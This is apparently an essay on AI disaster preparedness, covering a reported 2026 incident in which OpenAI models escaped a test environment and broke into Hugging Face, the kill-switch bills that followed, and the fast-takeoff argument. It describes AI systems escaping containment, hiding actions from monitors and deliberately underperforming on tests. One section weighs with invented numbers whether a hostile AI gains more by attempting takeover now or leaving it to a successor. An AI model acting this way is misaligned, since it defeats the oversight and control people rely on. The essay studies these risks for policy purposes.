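The harm was also easy to imagine. Officials had lived through WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, and they knew what criminals or a foreign government could do with a supply of unknown flaws. The demonstration was therefore persuasive partly because of earlier disasters. A demonstration of an equally serious but unfamiliar danger might have caused much less concern.

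### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

The incident caused some real harm, but as a sign of what AI systems might do, it was closer to a near miss. People described it in both of the ways that Dillon and her colleagues studied. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI said that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents had detected and stopped the intrusion. The congressmen who introduced a bill two days later said the danger from advanced AI was "no longer theoretical". Both descriptions were fair because, as with the tank and the valve, the defences had worked, but models under test had also done something many people would have thought unlikely.

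Bill Gates was less alarmed about AI systems that nobody could shut down, saying that AI could not yet seize computers by itself and resist being turned off (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He wanted policymakers to require monitoring rather than a shutdown mechanism. His preference is reasonable, and the break-in partly supports it, because Hugging Face had to notice the intrusion before anyone could stop it. However, a company that detects a problem still needs a way to stop the model.

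OpenAI said it was strengthening how it contains, monitors and tests models during development, and its controls on who can access them. Later, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the need for stronger safety measures, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These changes could matter more than anything Congress does this year. But no federal law required them, and the companies can quietly drop them, as shippers in Alaska did with the tanker rules.

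California had already passed a law in September 2025, without an AI disaster to prompt it. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. But a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in probably didn't qualify.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Its main requirement, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), is that developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability in an emergency.

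The bill was drafted before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although it looks like a two-day response. The draft on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. Its sponsors had a solution ready when a suitable problem appeared, much as Kingdon would have expected.

This may be why the bill fits the break-in badly. It covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also make the system available to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Any of the following then counts as a covered incident:

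- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

All of these count as covered incidents only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the break-in may not be a covered incident, because OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not released the model it was testing. An unreleased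 model has no outside customers to earn revenue from.

The department might still argue that the break-in counted. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the models got out. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A court might accept either argument.

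There is a good reason to exclude tests from reporting. Developers try to make models misbehave in tests so that they can fix the problem, and a company that had to report every instance might test less. Congress could keep this benefit while limiting the exclusion to tests that harm nobody outside the company.

The department could not easily make that change itself. The bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year afterwards, so it could perhaps add unreleased models. It could also add new products, which the bill might exclude if read literally, because a system launched this year had no revenue last year. But this requirement doesn't extend to the definition of covered incidents, so the exclusion for tests would probably remain until Congress amended the law.

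The department can issue an emergency order only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred". The incident need not be a disaster, and a system that hid its actions would be enough, but an expert's warning of an incident would not. Companies would have to build the shutdown mechanism in advance, which is probably the more useful part of the bill.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That would be a severe penalty for a company that only just met the revenue test, since it would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system. But a company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from the system would make more than the maximum fine by leaving it on. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

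### From July to December

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill introduced on the same day. Its main requirements include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It too came from earlier work. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a predecessor on 4 June, seven weeks before the break-in became public.

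The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) seems more likely to cover an event like the break-in, because it lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident without California's condition that somebody be hurt. The list makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer during a test, but not for loss of control. The bill's main difficulty was political, since as introduced it would have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered. The same kind of dispute had blocked a national data protection law after the Equifax breach.

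By September the policy window seemed to be closing. That month the Senate blocked Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to give humans a way to shut their systems down. Giella describes a lot of enthusiasm for stricter oversight but little progress towards federal law.

The November elections may have changed that. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, and on 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, called the election result a vote against big technology companies and cited the group's own poll, in which 81 per cent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. A campaign group's poll is weak evidence of why people voted as they did. In Kingdon's terms, the change came through the politics stream and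 did not need another incident. A series of computer outages that month at Microsoft, the FAA and elsewhere also kept the subject in the news, although the government concluded that they were not a cyberattack.

Lieu hoped to pass his bill in the weeks before the new Congress, but at the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act had not passed either, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws. The full text had not followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu was also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They may also face a veto from President Trump, who said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if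 his party lost.

### Attention without a federal law

The break-in drew attention and prompted bills almost as quickly as a disaster would have. So far it has led to no new federal law and, it seems, no large programme of public spending. Some of the bills' supporters would say, correctly, that four and a half months is too little time for Congress to act, since even the oil spill law took seventeen months.

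The case looks a lot like Equifax on most of the conditions that separated the earlier cyberattacks, which suggests a less comfortable explanation. Hardly anyone outside the two companies noticed any disruption. No federal agency had an emergency power over AI developers comparable to TSA's power over pipelines. Proposals were ready, but their supporters disagreed about state laws. Unlike with Equifax, nobody had to search for a culprit, because OpenAI had identified itself.

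Mythos led to more official action than the break-in did without causing any harm, so harm alone can't explain the difference. Officials could respond to Mythos without Congress, whereas the bills that followed the break-in needed Congress to pass them. An agency that already had power over AI developers might have acted on the break-in within weeks, as the FAA can when pilots report a dangerous procedure. Congress could give an agency that power before the next incident, but it would have to do so while nothing has gone badly wrong.

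Birkland allows two years for an event to show its effect on the agenda. For the Hugging Face break-in, that period would end in July 2028. Two years is sensible for oil tankers, which stay in service for decades, but AI developers will probably have replaced the models involved several times by then.

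## The argument from fast takeoff, premise by premise

The argument that a fast AI takeoff would catch societies undefended has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies normally make large defensive investments only after a disaster of the same kind.
2. A disaster helps only if society survives it, blames it on the right cause, and still has time to finish its defences before a decisive event.
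3. A fast takeoff may offer no such disaster.
4. So societies that behave as usual will meet the decisive event undefended.

The words "normally" and "may" make the premises easier to accept, but they also weaken the conclusion. Someone who accepts the second premise, and thinks the first and third each have an independent 60 per cent chance of holding, should give the conclusion a 36 per cent chance, which would still be alarming.

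### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the central idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), long before modern AI. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that trial and error can't work for such risks, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and earthquakes by going through many of them. In a footnote, he allowed that some existential risks have milder versions. For instance, small meteors hit the Earth often enough to help scientists estimate the chance of a large impact. But he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent. Much of the disagreement about the third premise is over whether AI has one.

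The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) describes how people neglect rare catastrophes because they have no experience of them and can't call an example to mind. In a tragedy of the commons, by contrast, people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery because each gains by taking more, but they can learn from experience to stop. People's concern about rare catastrophes also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, and the law deters too little, since nobody can sue or punish those responsible after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

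Wiener argued that the best reason to act early is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. Uncertainty alone can be a reason to wait if someone can still act later. Wiener also warned that badly chosen precautions can create other catastrophic risks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, added a social explanation in his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored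 it. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it.

Yudkowsky thinks people notice the smoke but don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm may be weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everyone learns at once that it is acceptable to leave. He predicted that there would be signs of AGI approaching but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because experts would dispute every sign until almost the end. He concluded that people who wait for agreement will "not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case", a line that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted.

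This also helps explain why focusing events prompt action, since everyone learns of them at once, so nobody has to be the first to look alarmed.

The prediction has held up only partly. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI research groups to go on ridiculing the danger until the end. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI might soon speed up its own development so much that years of progress would take months or less, and that people could lose control of it. The co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Their warning makes it much easier for others to express alarm, but it falls far short of general agreement that it is time to act.

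### When leaders' own lives are at stake

The first premise is at best a tendency, since governments and companies repaired their software before the year 2000 and began replacing vulnerable encryption without waiting for a disaster. In 2026, some people who were worried about AI gave another reason to doubt the premise. They argued that politicians could put off preparing for an oil spill or a blackout because neither was likely to kill them. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so leaders who understood this would treat it like a possible war. Their main example was nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

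In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that an atomic bomb might need only a small amount of uranium. The United States later spent about $2 billion building one, most of it before the first test in July 1945. But this money was spent on developing the weapon rather than a defence against it, and the original motive was fear that Germany would build one first.

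The Cold War provides better evidence for the reply. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the United States and Canada built chains of radar stations across the far north to detect bombers. This was a large investment against a kind of attack neither country had suffered, although Americans who remembered Pearl Harbor needed little persuading that a surprise attack was possible. Around 1960 the American government also built a secret bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, while Congress repeatedly cut the money officials requested to protect the public.

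Leaders were much slower to accept limits on their own weapons. In 1946 both the United States and the Soviet Union proposed to abolish nuclear weapons, but they couldn't agree on inspections or who would disarm first. Bostrom points out that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it. The Washington-Moscow hotline and the partial nuclear test ban both came in 1963, within a year of a near miss, the Cuban missile crisis.

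When leaders fear for their own lives, they seem to become willing to spend money against an enemy, but not to restrain their own side. This is discouraging for AI, because a country's own companies are building the systems that worry people. A government afraid of a rival's AI may well tell those companies to hurry.

The reply also depends on leaders believing in the danger, and some informed people would be hard to convince. Researchers working with the psychologist Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe for humanity at about 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise it only to about 0.25 per cent after a series of worsening incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They may have expected such incidents to provoke a response strong enough to keep the remaining risk low, so the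 small increase doesn't necessarily mean they would dismiss the deaths.

### How long defences take

The second premise is partly about time. Response lags have ranged from weeks to decades, depending on the disaster and on what counts as a response:

| Event | New law | Enforceable rules | Protection in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* spill | 17 months | Not traced here | About three decades, for double hulls |
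| Attacks of 11 September | 69 days | Four months, for cockpit doors | 19 months |
| 2003 blackout | Almost two years | Three years and ten months | Direct causes mostly fixed in under 11 months, without a law |
| 2021 Texas freeze | Four months | Eight months for power stations, 18 for gas facilities | Unclear |
| Colonial Pipeline attack | None needed | Three weeks for reporting, ten and a half for protection | Unclear |
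| SolarWinds breach | 15 months, for a law on reporting attacks | Unfinished after almost six years | Not yet |

The table is biased towards success because it leaves out disasters that led to little, such as the Equifax breach. Even so, only the Colonial Pipeline attack led to enforceable protection in under three months. The last column matters most because a rule protects nobody until companies comply.

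A simple model shows how such lags matter when time is short. Suppose survivable disasters happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, a decisive event is T years away, and defences built in response to a disaster take L years to finish. A disaster then helps only if it happens in the first T − L years. The chance of at least one in that period is 1 − exp(−r(T − L)), because exp(−x) is the chance of no disasters when x are expected. If T is smaller than L, the chance is zero.

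The table below assumes one disaster every two years on average (r = 0.5). The last column uses a quarter of that rate, assuming that only one disaster in four leads to a fitting response. The Swiss record was slightly worse, with three policy changes after thirteen major floods.

| Years remaining (T) | Years to build defences (L) | Chance of a disaster in time | If only one in four leads to a fitting response |
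|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 78% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 91% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 22% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 68% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 31% | 9% |

With five years left, the chance that a disaster happens early enough for defences to be finished in time rises from 78 to 91 per cent if the lag is cut from two years to three months. With one year left, the same cut raises the chance from zero to 31 per cent. Even ten disasters a year wouldn't help in that case without a shorter lag, because defences that take two years can't be finished in one.

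The model's assumption of a constant disaster rate is probably too optimistic, because more capable AI can do more damage. If the same 2.5 disasters are expected over five years but the rate rises steadily from zero, more of them come near the end. With a two-year lag, the chance that at least one comes in time then falls from 78 to 59 per cent.

On the other hand, AI could shorten the lag. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace in largely digital areas such as cybersecurity, because both can move at the speed of AI. Biology is less promising. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it to one person at a time. L therefore differs between areas. Three months might be realistic for repairing important software, but it would be far too optimistic for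 building vaccine factories.

### Drawing the right lesson

A disaster that comes in time can still lead to the wrong response. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In it, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies respond that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, so they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

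Yudkowsky and Soares also use COVID-19 to argue that a large shock doesn't by itself make people act sensibly. Some experts had warned for years that unsafe laboratories could start a pandemic, and researchers still dispute whether a laboratory started this one. Yet governments did not jointly ban the riskiest virus research.

Their example of the invasion of Iraq could support either side. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and they used the 11 September attacks to justify it, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Similarly, politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a modest AI disaster to pass a ban. The outcome would depend on whose proposal was ready, as Kingdon would expect.

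In 2026 MIRI published eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to prompt effective action on superintelligence:

- It is likely to happen at all.
- It happens early enough for people to respond.
- It is visceral, so that people feel it.
- It is sudden, so that people don't get used to it gradually.
- It is unexpected enough to change people's minds.
- People blame it on AI.
- It turns people against further AI development, which MIRI calls backlash.
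- Somebody has a workable policy ready.

MIRI applied all but the last of these to several kinds of event. A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral and sudden but hard to trace to AI, and doctors would probably use AI to fight it. A cyberattack on power or water supplies would be easier to connect with AI, but people have seen many cyberattacks before and would probably react by buying AI for defence. Military uses of AI tend to arrive gradually and look like an advantage. MIRI concluded that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments shouldn't wait for one.

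Several of these conditions are familiar from Kingdon and Birkland, but backlash is not. It reflects MIRI's goal of stopping the development of superintelligence. If a cyberattack led to a huge programme of software repairs, MIRI would count this as backlash diverted into resilience, while anyone who wanted hardening would call it a success. The list therefore makes incidents look less useful for defensive investment than they probably are.

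A long list of conditions can also make a qualifying incident seem less likely than it is. If an incident had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, independently, it would have only a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all. But the conditions aren't independent, since an event that people feel strongly is usually sudden too. There may also be several incidents, and if five independent ones each had a 17 per cent chance, the chance that at least one met all eight conditions would be about 60 per cent.

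### Whether weaker systems would fail first

People who expect warnings before a decisive event usually point out that AI abilities are uneven. A system can be very good at writing code but bad at judging whether a plan will work. If many flawed systems are in use, at least one will probably try something harmful too early and fail. People may also use AI to do harm, or rely on a well-meaning system for a job it can't do. The Hugging Face break-in, which defenders detected and stopped, could be an early example of a clumsy attempt.

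Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", because a system that could defeat humanity would have no reason to reveal itself before it was ready. They also don't expect damage to grow in proportion to ability, just as an animal a tenth of the way from ape to human doesn't get a tenth of the way to the moon. Early signs may be only mild, such as escape attempts in laboratory tests, and people may have stopped paying attention by the time an attempt succeeds.

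One of these views is mainly about weak systems and the other is about very strong ones, so they conflict only over what a hostile system of middling ability would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a system has a 2 per cent chance of taking control if it acts now and a 60 per cent chance if it is still running in a year. If its developer will probably replace it before then, leaving it only a 3 per cent chance of still running, its chance of success from waiting is 1.8 per cent. Acting now is slightly better for the system, although the attempt would almost certainly fail in view of people.

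This calculation changes if the system expects its successor to share its goals, because it can then leave the attempt to the successor. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, those with goals their developers didn't intend, could corrupt the development of the next generation. Frequent replacement therefore makes warnings more likely only if hostile goals don't carry over, and nobody knows whether they would.

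One MIRI researcher put rough numbers on the pessimistic view, while warning that they were not stable or reliable. The researcher guessed that there was a 12 per cent chance that AI would ever cause a shock about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September and at least a tenth as deadly, and a 6 per cent chance that it would do so more than six years before AGI settled the world's future. On these figures, even if a shock came, there would be only an even chance of it coming that early.

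A slow takeoff might not provide a focusing event either. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, predicts in its *Q&A* (2026) that people would lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase borrowed from Hemingway. During the gradual part, the public and officials might never discover the problem together on a single day. The third premise could therefore be true even if AI took many years to pass human ability.

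### How fast a takeoff might be

Estimates of takeoff length published in 2025 and 2026 range from well under a year to several years, partly because they measure different things. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was among the fastest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario has AI pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, roughly six to nine months later.

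In later work, the AI Futures Project divides the process into stages. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. A later stage, still short of superintelligence, is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate that getting from the Automated Coder to that stage would take 1.5 years at full speed.

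In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found that real progress had been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The forecasters also began to account for the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecasts. One gave a 25 per cent chance that unknown bottlenecks would make any takeoff last at least six months. However, their model still leaves out AI's possible effect on chip design and production, which could shorten a long takeoff.

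Chan and colleagues explain how the acceleration could happen once AI does all the research on AI software. Better software would supply more and better researchers, who would improve the software again. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Economists compare these effects using a number called r, the returns to research effort (unrelated to the rate of disasters above). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

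Those eighteen months would contain roughly four to six years of progress at today's pace, depending on whether most of the acceleration came late. But progress might be slower than that, because researchers need computing power for experiments, the largest training runs can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

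An eighteen-month takeoff isn't fast by the strict definition of months or less, but it would be shorter than many of the lags in the table. With T = 1.5 and r = 0.5 in the timing model, there is no chance of a disaster early enough for the response to arrive in time if the lag is two years, and a 46 per cent chance if it is three months.

This counts only the time after the takeoff starts, but a disaster before then could also help. At three-quarters of the pace of *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and another eighteen months would take us to the end of 2028, about two years from December 2026. However, one of the forecasters gives only a 60 per cent chance that the Automated Coder will arrive by January 2030, even if developers go as fast as they technically can. There may therefore be many more years in which to learn from a smaller disaster. The third premise depends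 on when the takeoff begins as well as on how fast it is.

### A record kept by survivors

Societies have always survived wars, plagues and accidents and learned from them, but this doesn't refute the argument, because if a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would have been left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this gap in the historical record the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

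For example, imagine 1,000 civilisations that each face a 1 per cent chance of destruction a year, and another 1,000 that each face a 0.01 per cent chance. After 70 years, about 495 of the first group and 993 of the second are left. Historians in every surviving civilisation find the same record, with no destruction in it, so a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

It may still be some evidence, because someone chosen at random from all survivors would be about twice as likely to come from the safer group. Philosophers disagree about whether real people should reason as if they had been chosen this way.

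One solution is to use records that don't depend on anyone's survival. An impact large enough to prevent humans from evolving could not appear in the Earth's recent past, but it could appear on the Moon, so lunar craters give a less biased count of large impacts. Smaller disasters and near misses also help, because people usually survive to record them.

The anthropic shadow probably matters more for nuclear war than for AI. Eighty years without a nuclear war could reflect either low risk or good luck, and survivors can't easily tell which. AI has never seized control of the world mainly because nobody has built a system capable of it, so Bostrom's point about the lack of precedent is enough to explain why history is a poor guide to AI.

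### Three ways to respond

Someone who takes the argument seriously could invest in defenses before there is proof, keep proposals ready to use after smaller incidents, or tie action to what tests show AI can do.

Investing before proof follows most directly from Wiener. It doesn't depend on a disaster, so it works even when T is smaller than L. Chan and colleagues recommend starting many preparations now, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. They suggest better medical defences against engineered diseases and emergency plans for a loss of control. As usual, funding protection against something that hasn't happened is difficult. Officials may also buy the wrong defences, as the United States arguably did with much of its homeland security budget. It makes sense to start with measures that would be useful anyway, such as vaccine production and software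 repair.

Keeping proposals ready is much cheaper. A finished bill can shorten L by months or years, which is especially useful when T is short. But it helps little if no incident comes in time, and it may not fit the incident that does come. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered the break-in that drew attention to it. Another difficulty, raised in a comment on the LessWrong post *The AI Safety community*, is how much people will already depend on the AI system that causes the incident. If hospitals and banks rely on it, shutting it down may cause a second disaster, and even a well-drafted shutdown order may be hard to carry out.

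Companies and governments can try to act before harm occurs by tying safeguards to measured capability. They decide in advance that if a model passes a certain test, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, particular safeguards must be in place before development continues. People who disagree about the future can accept such a rule because it imposes little burden if the capability never appears. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that there is a decent chance much stronger action will eventually be justified, but that this depends on stronger evidence of imminent danger. Capability tests are one way to get that evidence before anyone is hurt.

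Anthropic's own history is discouraging. In 2023 the company promised to pause training, or delay releasing models, if their abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, who may build the same dangerous system anyway, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that such a pause would make nobody safer. But it could have argued the same in 2023, and outsiders who had counted on the promise lost their protection around the time models were becoming powerful enough for it to matter. Alaska's tanker rules had lapsed in a similar way.

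The reversal is strong evidence against thresholds that a company sets for itself and can withdraw. It is much weaker evidence against legal thresholds, which would bind domestic competitors equally and so remove most of the disadvantage of stopping relative to them, though not to foreign rivals. Congress would have to pass the law before a disaster, but it might find that easier than paying for defences in advance, because most of the cost would arise only if a model crossed the threshold.

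Such a law would also need reliable measurements. Chan and colleagues point out that companies often use their most capable systems internally first, so outsiders may not see when AI begins to speed up its own development. They recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI does and how fast it is improving. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. Regulators would therefore need to set thresholds well below the level they considered dangerous, which would give companies a reason to object.

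### Whether hardening would matter

All of this assumes that defences would help. Yudkowsky and Soares think that once a rogue superintelligence exists, humanity has essentially already lost. Unlike a river held back by a levee, a system far more capable than its opponents would search for whatever they had failed to protect. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a society that spent ten years hardening its power grid would lose almost as surely as one that did nothing. The only useful preparation would be to avoid building such a system, or to delay building it until people knew how to control it.

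But superintelligence isn't the only source of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of the risk of a decisive event comes from weaker AI systems or people using them, and that hardening would halve this part and leave the rest unchanged. Hardening would then remove 20 per cent of the total risk, which would be worth a great deal of money. Someone who put the share at 2 per cent would expect hardening to remove only 1 per cent of the total, and might reasonably prefer to put the effort into limiting AI development.

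Some defences would be most useful before the point at which Yudkowsky and Soares think defence becomes hopeless. Monitoring and containment inside AI companies could stop a dangerous system while it was still weak enough, and secure computers would make it harder for such a system to spread.

Better defences could also reduce the number of warnings by stopping clumsy attacks from weaker systems before they cause survivable disasters. The public may then conclude that AI is safe. Hospitals and power stations still need protection, but this is a reason to investigate the attacks that defences stop and publish the findings, as aviation does with its near misses.
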